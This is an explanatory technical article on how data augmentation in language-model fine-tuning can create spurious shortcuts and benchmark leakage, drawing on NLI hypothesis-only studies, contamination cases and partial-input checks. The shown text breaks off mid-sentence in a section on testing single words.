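# Data Augmentation, Spurious Shortcuts and Leaderboard Scores in Fine-Tuned Language Models

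## Data augmentation, shortcuts, leakage and leaderboards explained

Data augmentation means enlarging a training set with examples derived from existing ones or written by a model. Developers of language models use it mostly in fine-tuning, where they take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Labelled examples are expensive, so a developer who has ten thousand may paraphrase each one, translate it, change a few words, or have a stronger model write fifty thousand more in the same style. If the resulting model scores four points higher than its predecessor on a public leaderboard, the developer, a reviewer or a prospective customer has to work out what the gain means.

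The usual reading rests on a convention of machine learning that Hardt (2025) describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* as one simple trick. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, allow any method on the training set, and rank models by their results on the test set, which is then called a benchmark. Because the model was not trained on the test questions, its right answers count as evidence that it can answer similar ones. Hardt also warns that researchers may, over time, build models that exploit peculiarities of the data, making the test score a skewed measure of ability.

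Leaderboards publish rankings of models, and they differ in who can see the test questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues compare several designs in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Stanford's HELM makes all its prompts, outputs and scoring public, so anyone can check a result or train on the questions. Scale AI's SEAL keeps its questions private. The competition platform Kaggle gives entrants public feedback while they work but bases the final ranking on a hidden test set. Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but outsiders must then trust an organisation that may have commercial ties to the companies it ranks. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model sends the hidden questions through its provider's servers, where the provider can log them.

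Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models using human votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The *FAQ* says the votes are turned into ratings using the Bradley-Terry system, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. An Arena rating therefore measures what voters prefer on prompts they choose themselves, rather than accuracy on a fixed list of questions.

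### Natural language inference and the 2018 experiments

Much of the evidence on misleading gains comes from natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, called the premise, entails a second sentence, called the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled "neutral" because it may or may not be true. The label depends on the relation between the two sentences, so a reader who sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

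The best-known NLI dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. The later MultiNLI dataset extended this method to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

In 2018, two groups working in parallel trained classifiers on these datasets with the premises removed. Such a classifier is called a partial-input baseline because it receives only part of each question, too little to solve the task properly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural sentence encoder. Both papers compared the results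 with a majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

| Accuracy (%) | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | about 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | about 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A classifier could therefore label two thirds of SNLI pairs correctly without performing inference. Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten NLI datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. On one of the six, their classifier even beat the best published result for systems that read both sentences. On the other four, it learned nothing useful and predicted the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. Developers repeat this procedure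 when they augment data by having a model write new examples for a given label.

The cues came from the workers' habits. They wrote entailed hypotheses by generalising, so a dog became an animal, a guitar an instrument, and an exact number "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail, often an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a purpose that the premise did not mention. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or said that the people in the picture were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The example about the two dogs comes from SNLI's guidelines for workers, and it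 contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

Patterns of this kind are artefacts. They predict the label because of how people made the data, not because of the task. An artefact becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence that language models rely on artefacts and that this damages their performance on other kinds of data.

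A hypothesis-only classifier can reveal an artefact, but it cannot show that a full NLI system uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into easy items, which their classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong, and tested three leading systems that read both sentences. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests heavy reliance on the cues, though some of it may have other causes. For example, a system that has learned that dogs are animals has learned part of the task. Cues alone also cannot explain the 72.7% score, because the hard items were chosen for being ones where the cues failed.

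Researchers still test how well models score when shown only the hypothesis. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. The equivalent for multiple-choice tests is to show a model the answer options without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 still picked the right option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. They do not regard every such success as a flaw. In their written reasoning, three other models often tried to reconstruct the missing question, which takes some knowledge of the subject. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

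### Four explanations of a gain

A higher score after augmentation can come about in four ways, and several may be at work in the same model.

The developer hopes the model learned the task. An NLI model that has will reject "The pets are sitting on a couch" when the premise describes the dogs running through a field, and accept it when the premise changes to "Two dogs are sitting on a couch". The changed pair is a counterfactual example, edited as little as possible to change its correct label. A real improvement should also appear on a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability that the developer did not target in training.

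The model may instead have learned a shortcut. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and collected new hypotheses from them. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the machine-written sets, against 72% on SNLI. In GPT-4's training set of 133,629 pairs, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times, mostly as a stock contradiction. Adding these pairs to the training data teaches a model to treat a pool as a sign of contradiction. This raises its score only if the test follows the same pattern, as it would if GPT-4 had also written the test. Other cues also occur in SNLI. A hypothesis containing "sleeping" is a contradiction 91% of the time in GPT-4's set and 84% of the time in SNLI, so the new data could strengthen a shortcut that raises scores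 on SNLI's own test.

Leakage, which many papers call contamination, means that test items or equivalent material enter the training data. Augmentation can cause it directly, as happened with Soofi S, a German and English model. Its developers built a dataset of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. One benchmark, GPQA, has no training portion, and the only file its publishers released carries the default label "train". The developers' software selected files by label, so paraphrases and German translations of the test questions went into the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3 to 43.4, and that the developers learned of the leak only when outsiders inspected the published data.

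A test item can leak into training data in different wording. The training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes mathematics test problems that appeared in candidate training data in Chinese translation. Some of them asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. The developers removed these problems before training, but a search for matching wording would have found almost no overlap.

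Duplicates can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned a model on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other, but stayed flat on a control benchmark of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The control is weak, because the model scored 28% on the puzzles, close to the 24% expected from guessing, and a test that hard might not show a modest improvement.

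Finally, the model may have been trained on the benchmark's question format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines training on the test task as preparing a model for a benchmark's kind of question without using its test items. The researchers consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, the difference disappeared.

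Another of their experiments suggests that practice with the answer format can raise scores. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones on ARC when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead on the same questions. Thousands of machine-written multiple-choice questions in an augmented training set could give a model the same kind of practice.

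### Why the score alone does not settle the cause

An accuracy score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so a right answer counts the same whether the model compared premise and hypothesis, reacted to the word "sleeping", remembered a paraphrase or had become used to picking from a list of options. The size of a gain doesn't reveal its cause either. Soofi S gained 11 points on the leaked GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 18 on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 9 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually, with no jump when the leaked data came in, and the developers saw nothing unusual in the curve. These figures don't show how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak.

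A model's rank is just as ambiguous. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four public base models, the kind that developers download and fine-tune, on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base came first with an average of 85.2. The researchers then marked a test item as wrong if the model had written it out in full, with its answer, without having seen it in the prompt. ERNIE's average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is severe because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised, so 68.6 is not an estimate of ERNIE's ability. The finding also shows developers that a model can contain leaked items before any augmentation begins.

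The explanations come apart when the developer measures the gain somewhere else. If only one of them were at work, one would expect roughly the following pattern:

| What the model did | New questions for the same benchmark | Control benchmark in the same format | Same questions in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the task | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Learned a shortcut | Gain where the cue still holds | Gain only if the cue recurs there | Gain while the cue stays in the text |
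| Saw leaked items | Anywhere from none to the full gain | Little or none | Gain on the leaked questions |
| Practised the format | Gain | Gain | Little or none |

In real cases, a gain has a mixture of causes, and testing the finished model does not show which parts of its training produced it. To find out, developers need an ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of the training at a time to see how much the result depends on it. Each training condition in the study is called an arm. If the gain persists in an arm trained without the suspect examples, the model did not need them to achieve it.

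## How augmentation creates shortcuts and how models learn them

Augmentation saves labour because nobody labels the new examples by hand. A developer who rewrites a labelled text copies the old label onto the new version and assumes that it still fits. A developer who asks a model to write a contradiction assumes that the result is one and labels it "contradiction". When such assumptions fail systematically, the new data contain an artefact, which a model may learn as a shortcut. The common methods rest on different assumptions, so they fail in different ways.

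### Word-level edits

The simplest method changes a few words at random. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) proposed four operations that need little more than a thesaurus: replacing words with synonyms, inserting a synonym at a random place, swapping two words, and deleting words. In one of its examples, deletion turns "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life". The result is awkward, but most readers would probably still guess the same sentiment.

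The method assumes that a label stays correct after small random edits. This often holds when classifying single texts by sentiment or topic, because several words usually point to the same label. The edits raised average performance across five such tasks and two kinds of neural network from 76.9 to 79.9% with 500 training examples, and from 87.8 to 88.6% with the full training sets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT. Their evidence that the edits preserve labels is weak. They passed edited sentences through a trained classifier and found that its internal representations lay close to those of the originals. This means the classifier responded similarly to both versions, but a person might still have labelled them differently.

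In NLI, changing a single word can change the correct label. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *FlipDA*, applied the same four operations to 32 training examples from RTE, a set of premise-hypothesis pairs labeled "entailment" or "not entailment". One premise reported a case of rabies in Newfoundland, and its hypothesis stated that there had been a case of rabies. Random deletion removed the word "rabies" from the premise, but the pair kept the label "entailment". A different word-replacement method changed Lake Titicaca to Lake Havasu in a hypothesis about a naval base, again without changing the label.

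Training on the edited pairs lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a pretrained model with more than a billion parameters, from 81.95% to 77.38%. When the researchers corrected the wrong labels by hand and trained again, accuracy reached 83.39%. Wrong labels therefore seem to explain the loss, but the correction involved personal judgement, and the researchers present the experiment as an illustration rather than proof.

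Zhou and colleagues also noticed that edits turn entailment into non-entailment more often than the reverse, since it is easier to break a logical connection by accident than to create one. Wrong labels are therefore more common among pairs labeled as entailment. In many of these mislabeled pairs, the two sentences still share most of their words, so a model can fit them by learning that shared words mean entailment.

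Developers can also edit an example to change its label on purpose, as in the counterfactual examples they use to remedy shortcuts. They then have to trust that the new label is correct.

### Back-translation and paraphrase

A developer can also reword the whole text, either by machine-translating it into another language and back (back-translation) or, more recently, by asking a language model to paraphrase it. Both methods assume that the new text keeps the original meaning and therefore the original label.

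This is mostly true for single texts. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared methods on six datasets covering sentiment, news topics and the intent of user requests. In a manual check of a tenth of the new texts, all the paraphrases from language models were valid, as were 98 to 99% of the back-translations and 95 to 97% of the texts with inserted or swapped words. However, around 80% of the back-translations were duplicates, so they added little variety.

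In 267,300 fine-tuning runs by Cegin and colleagues, paraphrases from language models had a clear advantage over word insertion mainly when the developer started with 5 to 20 examples per label. In most comparisons, the two methods did not differ significantly. The researchers estimate that the paraphrases cost about $5, compared with $0.30 for word insertion on the same job.

Augmenting pairs of texts is harder, because rewording each text faithfully can still change how similar the two are. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, back-translated the MultiNLI training pairs through Spanish or Finnish, translating premise and hypothesis separately. A word that appeared in both sentences could therefore become two different words. Shared words are a known cue for entailment, so separate translation weakens the cue even when every label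 remains correct. The back-translated pairs replaced the originals, so the training set stayed the same size and extra data could not explain the results.

Training on pairs that had been translated into Finnish and back improved accuracy on translated tests but not on tests in their original language. Professional translators produced XNLI, an NLI test in 15 languages, from English, and they too translated premises and hypotheses separately. When the researchers machine-translated XNLI back into English, training on the back-translated pairs raised the average accuracy of the model RoBERTa from 77.7% to 82.3%. On XNLI's original English questions, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.4%. On a new test written directly in Spanish, a multilingual model scored 81.0% after training on the original pairs and 80.8% after training on the back-translated ones. The improvement thus came from training data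 that shared a peculiarity of translated tests. Artetxe and colleagues reject other researchers' explanation that similar gains came from data augmentation.

In tests of particular skills, training on back-translated data made RoBERTa less dependent on two shortcuts but worse at handling antonyms and numbers. With misleading shared words added, its accuracy was 64.9% after training on the original data and 80.6% after training on the back-translated data. With misleading negation, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 67.8%. However, it fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on an antonym, and it also fell on pairs that require reasoning about numbers.

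### Examples written for a given label

Developers can also have a model write new examples for each label without starting from existing ones. This is attractive when some labels are rare, because the model can write as many examples as the developer wants. As with the other methods, the text has to fit its label. The developer must also assume that irrelevant features of the text don't vary with the label, which is much harder to ensure.

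Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, tested the method on patents for assistive technology, which they sorted under 64 labels such as "Cochlear Implants". With 165 real patents for training, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.120. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. Adding machine-written texts raised the score to 0.702. Repeating the real patents to reach the same training set size instead gave 0.678, so most of the gain came from having more training texts, even when they were copies.

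A generator told to write about cochlear implants will probably use those words, and a classifier can then match label names without learning the category. The researchers masked the names in one check and removed them from the generator's instructions in another. With the main classifier, at least 86% of the gain survived each of their four checks. With a second classifier, ModernBERT, the gain almost vanished when they removed the names from the instructions. They traced this mainly to a problem with numerical precision, but more exact arithmetic recovered only 65% of the lost performance, so some doubt remains about ModernBERT.

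*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that machine-written text varies with its label. It was the first report on the researchers' machine-written version of SNLI, in which the label could usually be predicted from the hypothesis alone. The labels were mostly correct. In a manual check of 300 pairs from each source, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of the labels on GPT-4's pairs and 92.7% of those on SNLI's. A developer who checked only for wrong labels would have judged GPT-4's data slightly better than the human data.

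Certain words in the machine-written hypotheses predicted their labels. Thousands of Mistral 7B's hypotheses contained "not", and 94% of those were labeled contradictions. Of GPT-4's hypotheses containing "outdoors", 97% were entailments. "Someone" appeared in 4,092 of Llama 2's hypotheses, virtually all of them neutral. The instructions included an example of a neutral hypothesis with that word, and the model seems to have copied it. In their longer 2025 paper, Proebsting and Poliak report that a simple classifier using only ten words correctly labeled more than 60% of each machine-written set. With ten words from SNLI, the same kind of classifier barely beat the majority baseline.

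The cues in GPT-4's hypotheses also overlapped with those in the human-written ones. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, apparently because GPT-4 reproduced the crowd workers' patterns more consistently than the workers themselves did.

These early results come from 2023 models, and the researchers studied the models' output without the filtering that many developers apply. The 2025 paper reanalyses the same hypotheses, so it is not an independent replication, and no independent replication with current models seems to have appeared. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites several other studies in which machine-written text amplified biases or differed linguistically from human writing. Those findings make similar cues plausible in newer data but do not indicate how strong they are.

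### Reasoning traces from a teacher model

Many developers now fine-tune on worked solutions as well as answers. A stronger model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning step by step, and a smaller student model learns to produce the same text. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites work in which as few as 1,000 high-quality reasoning traces greatly improved a student model's math performance.

Developers assume that each trace reaches the answer through steps the student can use on new questions. Checking every step takes a lot of work, so they usually keep only the traces that end in the right answer.

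This filter fails when the teacher knew the answer in advance. If a teacher cannot solve a problem, developers often show it the correct answer and ask for a solution that reaches it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this practice while keeping the model, the problems and the filter the same. Training a model on its own solutions of this kind sharply lowered its accuracy. The solutions justified the given answer instead of deriving it, and typically stated it early. The instruction to work towards the answer caused the damage, rather than the mere presence of the answer. A student that learns to reason this way cannot do so on a new question, because it is not given the answer.

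*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar fault in solutions that a model writes by expanding an expert's solution. Because the expert's result is in the model's input, the model often forces its derivation to reach that result. Ordinary fine-tuning then gives every word of the solution equal weight, including the words that skip over a gap in the reasoning.

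The wording of a machine-written explanation sometimes reveals that the teacher model was given the label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) searched such explanations for phrases like "supports the given label", found about 50 cases in 10,000, and rewrote them by hand. A developer can search for these phrases, but a solution that works backwards from the label without mentioning it is much harder to spot.

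A trace can be useful even if its final answer is wrong, so the answer is a poor guide to what the trace teaches. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models improved after training only on traces with wrong final answers, sometimes more than after training on human-written solutions. The researchers suggest this happened because many of the individual steps were valid and the machine-written text was closer to the student models' own style. A teacher model may also have seen the test questions, which is a form of leakage.

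### Four routes to an artefact

These methods create artefacts in four main ways. First, an edit may change the true label while the old label stays in place, as happened when deletion removed "rabies". Such errors mostly add noise if they are spread evenly and at random, but they become an artefact when they are concentrated under one label or leave a recognisable trace.

A developer may also apply an edit unevenly across labels. Suppose that complaints make up 5% of a company's messages, and the developer paraphrases only the complaints to balance the data. Any message in the paraphrasing model's style is then a complaint. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined a real dataset with this kind of imbalance, GooseReason-0.7M. In each of its 700,000 multiple-choice questions, the right option is a passage removed from a real document, and the wrong options are replacements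 written by a model. A model trained on these questions could in principle learn to recognise the source of each option instead of solving the problem.

The third way augmentation can create a shortcut is through a generator that writes differently for each label, as GPT-4 did when it used the swimming pool to contradict a premise. The artefact can appear even when every label is correct and every example receives the same treatment.

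Augmentation can also multiply a cue in the original data. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every SNLI hypothesis with the words "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". Adding five paraphrases that keep those words gives the model six examples of the cue instead of one. Paraphrasing does not reliably remove such words. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted "Einstein" into positive texts and "Tokyo" into negative ones, then had Qwen2-7B paraphrase the texts. The inserted names survived 75.7% of the time.

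An invented example shows how an existing cue and a generator's habits can combine. A developer has 1,000 entailments and 1,000 contradictions. The hypothesis contains "not" in 100 of the entailments and 300 of the contradictions, so a hypothesis with "not" has a 75% chance of being a contradiction (300 out of 400). A rule could ignore the premise and answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise. It would get 300 contradictions and 900 entailments right, which is 60% of the data.

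The developer now uses a model to generate 2,000 more examples of each label. The model often writes a contradiction by negating the premise, so "not" appears in 1,200 of its contradictions but only 100 of its entailments.

| | Original data | Generated data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions with "not" | 300 of 1,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,500 of 3,000 |
| Entailments with "not" | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 2,000 | 200 of 3,000 |
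| Chance of contradiction given "not" | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy of the "not" rule | 60% | 77.5% | 72% |

In the combined training data, the chance of contradiction given "not" has risen from 75 to 88%, and the rule's accuracy from 60 to 72%. The rule is no better at inference. It would still score 60% on a test that resembles the original data, and 50% on a test where "not" is equally common under both labels. It would score 77.5% on a test from the same generator. If the developer had instead copied each original pair twice, neither percentage would have changed.

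### How models take up a cue

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested an extreme case of how readily a model learns a cue. They used LoRA, a popular method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on instead. They inserted a single date into every training text of one class and into none of the other class, then inserted dates into all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of the test texts to the class that the date had marked in training, compared with 14,003 for an untreated model. When the date had marked the other class, the model assigned 24,488 texts to that class. Country names and HTML tags also steered predictions, wherever they appeared in the text.

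Real data seldom contain such a perfect cue, and the researchers found that most words in clean datasets are weak predictors of the label. They also tried a less complete cue, marking only half of the training texts but filling a tenth of each marked text with inserted tokens. They measured reliance on the cue as the difference in accuracy between a test with the tokens and a clean test. For film reviews and the smallest LoRA add-on, the gap was 20 points in a model with 22 million parameters and about 1 point in Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion. A similar experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model produced a gap of 12 points, so a large model can still rely on the cue.

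A larger LoRA add-on increased the model's reliance on the cue when the cue was a single token, but usually reduced it when there were many tokens. The researchers conclude that longer training does not solve the problem, although the 20-point gap shrank to about 5 points when they extended training from 500 to 30,000 steps. Their main experiments compare LoRA settings with one another, not with full fine-tuning, so they do not show that LoRA is unusually vulnerable.

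A cue can also be stylistic. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted texts by emotion and linked various cues to the labels. In one version, the word "honestly" appeared in all of the excited texts, some of the amused and joyful ones, and none of the neutral ones. BERT scored 91.4% on a test with the same pattern and 20.3% when the researchers reversed it, worse than guessing among four emotions. In another version, they had a language model rewrite the texts in formal or casual English and linked formality to the labels. BERT's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2% when they reversed that link. A developer who searches only for suspicious words would miss a cue like formality.

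Sentence structure can also act as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The researchers kept the wording vague so that it gave no hint of the subject. The models completed 92 to 94% of the pairs correctly with the usual pattern, but only 40 to 51% with a pattern from another subject area. On these mismatched patterns, the largest model (13 billion parameters) did no better than the smallest (1 billion).

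Changing a sentence's meaning affected accuracy less than changing its structure. Accuracy stayed at 90 to 93% when the researchers replaced key words with antonyms but kept the usual pattern. It fell to 13 to 24% when they filled the same pattern with random words, so the models needed a reasonably fluent sentence as well as a familiar structure. A developer who generates all the geography questions from one template and all the history questions from another risks teaching a model to link each template with its subject.

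Shaib and colleagues also looked for this link in existing models. On a test of sentiment in tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with slightly reworded versions of familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. But the researchers had classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, so part of the gap follows from how they sorted the templates. They also found drops in GPT-4o but call those results speculative, because they could not confirm that it had trained on the relevant data.

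The training method may matter too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers, with DPO and KTO, which also use examples of bad answers. They planted artefacts in either 10% or 90% of the training data. For instance, when the questions were about a document, only the correct answers contained a date. They trained 162 versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

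Supervised fine-tuning did better than DPO and KTO on most of the document questions, with accuracies of roughly 40 to 48% against 30 to 34%. DPO and KTO did better on mathematics. More contaminated data often reduced accuracy, but in some cases accuracy held steady or rose. Because the study had no arm without planted artefacts, a method that scores higher on mathematics may resist the cue better or may just suit mathematics better. The change in accuracy between 10 and 90% contamination, which varied with the task, is more informative than the ranking of the methods.

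### Why training favours a simple, frequent cue

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is relevant to the task. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the model's predictions. A word such as "not" is easy to use because a pretrained model already recognises it, so a small adjustment can tie it to a label. If the word is frequent, it appears in many batches and pushes the weights in the same direction each time. Comparing a premise with a hypothesis requires different knowledge for different pairs, so the training signal is less uniform.

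Once a model has learned a cue, it learns less from the examples that contain that cue. Under the usual training objective, the push towards the correct label is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. In the invented dataset, the model first gives "contradiction" a probability of 50%, so the push from a contradiction is 0.5. After the model has learned what "not" predicts, it gives the contradictions with "not" a probability of 88%, and the push from each falls to 0.12. Half of the contradictions now teach the model very little, although it has not yet learned to use the premise. In the LoRA experiment with a date in every text of one class, the date predicted the class perfectly, so the error could fall almost to zero without the model using anything else in the text.

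The same arithmetic explains why a model does not always rely on a cue. Among the 4,300 pairs without "not", 65% are entailments, so a model that uses only this cue still makes large errors on them, and those errors push it to learn other features. The 200 entailments that do contain "not" push against the cue with a force of 0.88 each. A cue therefore has less influence when it is rare or when many examples contradict it. This fits the back-translation experiment, in which the model relied less on shared words after translation had made them a weaker sign of entailment. Counterfactual augmentation applies the same principle by deliberately adding examples that contradict a cue.

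A model's earlier training also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. If it can already do the task, its errors are small from the start, so learning a cue can reduce them only slightly. This may be why Llama-3-8B relied much less on inserted tokens than the 22-million-parameter model did, though results from the 24-billion-parameter model suggest that earlier training doesn't reliably prevent this reliance.

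Xin describes a cue that a model may not have used. In GooseReason-0.7M, a classifier given only surface statistics, such as how rare the words were, could barely tell original text from machine-written options, scoring 0.562 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Xin trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on a version in which a model had reworded every option. Xin then tested both copies on reworded questions with one of the original wrong options put back. This lowered the first copy's accuracy by 2.1 points and the second's by 2.7, so training on the original data had not made the model easier to mislead.

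However, this evidence is weak. Each copy was trained only once, for 60 steps, and scored between 19 and 30% on questions where guessing yields 25%, so neither had learned much. The option meant to mislead the model was also machine-written, so there was no particular reason to expect a model that had learned to prefer original text to choose it.

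## Checking augmented data for shortcuts before training

Reading augmented examples one at a time works well for catching wrong labels but poorly for catching artefacts. A contradiction about swimming in a pool looks fine on its own, and the problem appears only when the dataset contains thousands like it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) that artefacts are visible only across a whole dataset, which is where a model picks them up during training. A developer therefore needs checks that cover the whole dataset. Most of them require only a small classifier or a word count, so they take little compute compared with a fine-tuning run.

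### Partial-input baselines before and after augmentation

The hypothesis-only experiments of 2018 used a procedure that works for any dataset whose examples have several parts. The developer chooses one part to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on the reduced training set, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. To check augmented data, the developer does this once for the original examples and once for the augmented set, and compares each accuracy with the majority baseline. The developer must recalculate that baseline for each test set because augmentation often changes how common each label is.

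In the invented dataset where "not" marked contradictions, a hypothesis-only classifier that learned only the "not" rule would increase its lead over the 50% majority baseline from 10 to 22 points.

The comparison is fair only if all versions of a source item stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a paraphrase of a hypothesis it has already seen, and its score will rise even if the data contain no artefact. The two training sets should also be the same size, since classifiers often improve just from seeing more examples. It helps to test both classifiers on held-out original examples and held-out new examples separately:

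| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The classifier trained on original data scores higher on new examples than on original ones | The new examples repeat existing cues more consistently |
| The classifier trained on augmented data beats the other one, but only on new examples | The augmentation added cues of its own |
| The classifier trained on augmented data also beats the other one on original examples | The augmentation made existing cues easier to learn, which could raise a benchmark score without better inference |

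A test set written by one language model may still share cues with training data written by another. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI.

A rise in the partial-input score means that a classifier can predict more of the labels without doing the task, but the size of the rise does not show how much of a later benchmark gain is spurious. A fall may mean that the augmentation weakened a cue, but wrong labels also lower the score because they make labels harder to predict overall.

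The part to keep depends on the task and is not always obvious. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model can find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. In one of them, Who&When Pro, the developers had inserted an error into one step of each log. Finding it should require comparing steps, for instance noticing that the agent claims to hold a book it never found. Xu and Gao gave a simple word-based classifier one step at a time, and it picked the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 logs from another. GPT-4.1, which saw whole logs, found 58.8% of the errors in the first system's logs.

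An even cruder rule, picking the last step that contains any reasoning text, worked in 310 of those 311 logs because the software that inserted the errors had left the reasoning field empty in all later steps. Developers who augment data by inserting errors automatically run the same risk, so they should also try baselines that use only the formatting, the length or which fields are empty.

A different check is useful when a developer plans to edit examples with some labels more than others, such as by paraphrasing only the complaints. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, gave film reviews random labels and then made one kind of edit, such as shuffling words or duplicating punctuation, only to reviews with one of the labels. The edit was therefore the only thing a model could use to predict the label. When the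 researchers edited every review with that label, all four models they tested learned to recognise each of the eight edits. When they edited only a small share, an older network without pretraining was the most sensitive to the edits on average, but the least sensitive to shuffled words.

A developer can run this experiment with their own paraphrasing model. If a classifier learns to recognise the paraphrases, the developer should paraphrase the same share of examples under every label.

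### Testing single words

A partial-input baseline shows that the labels are predictable, but not which words make them so. For a single word, the developer can compare how often a label occurs alongside it with how often one would expect the label by chance:

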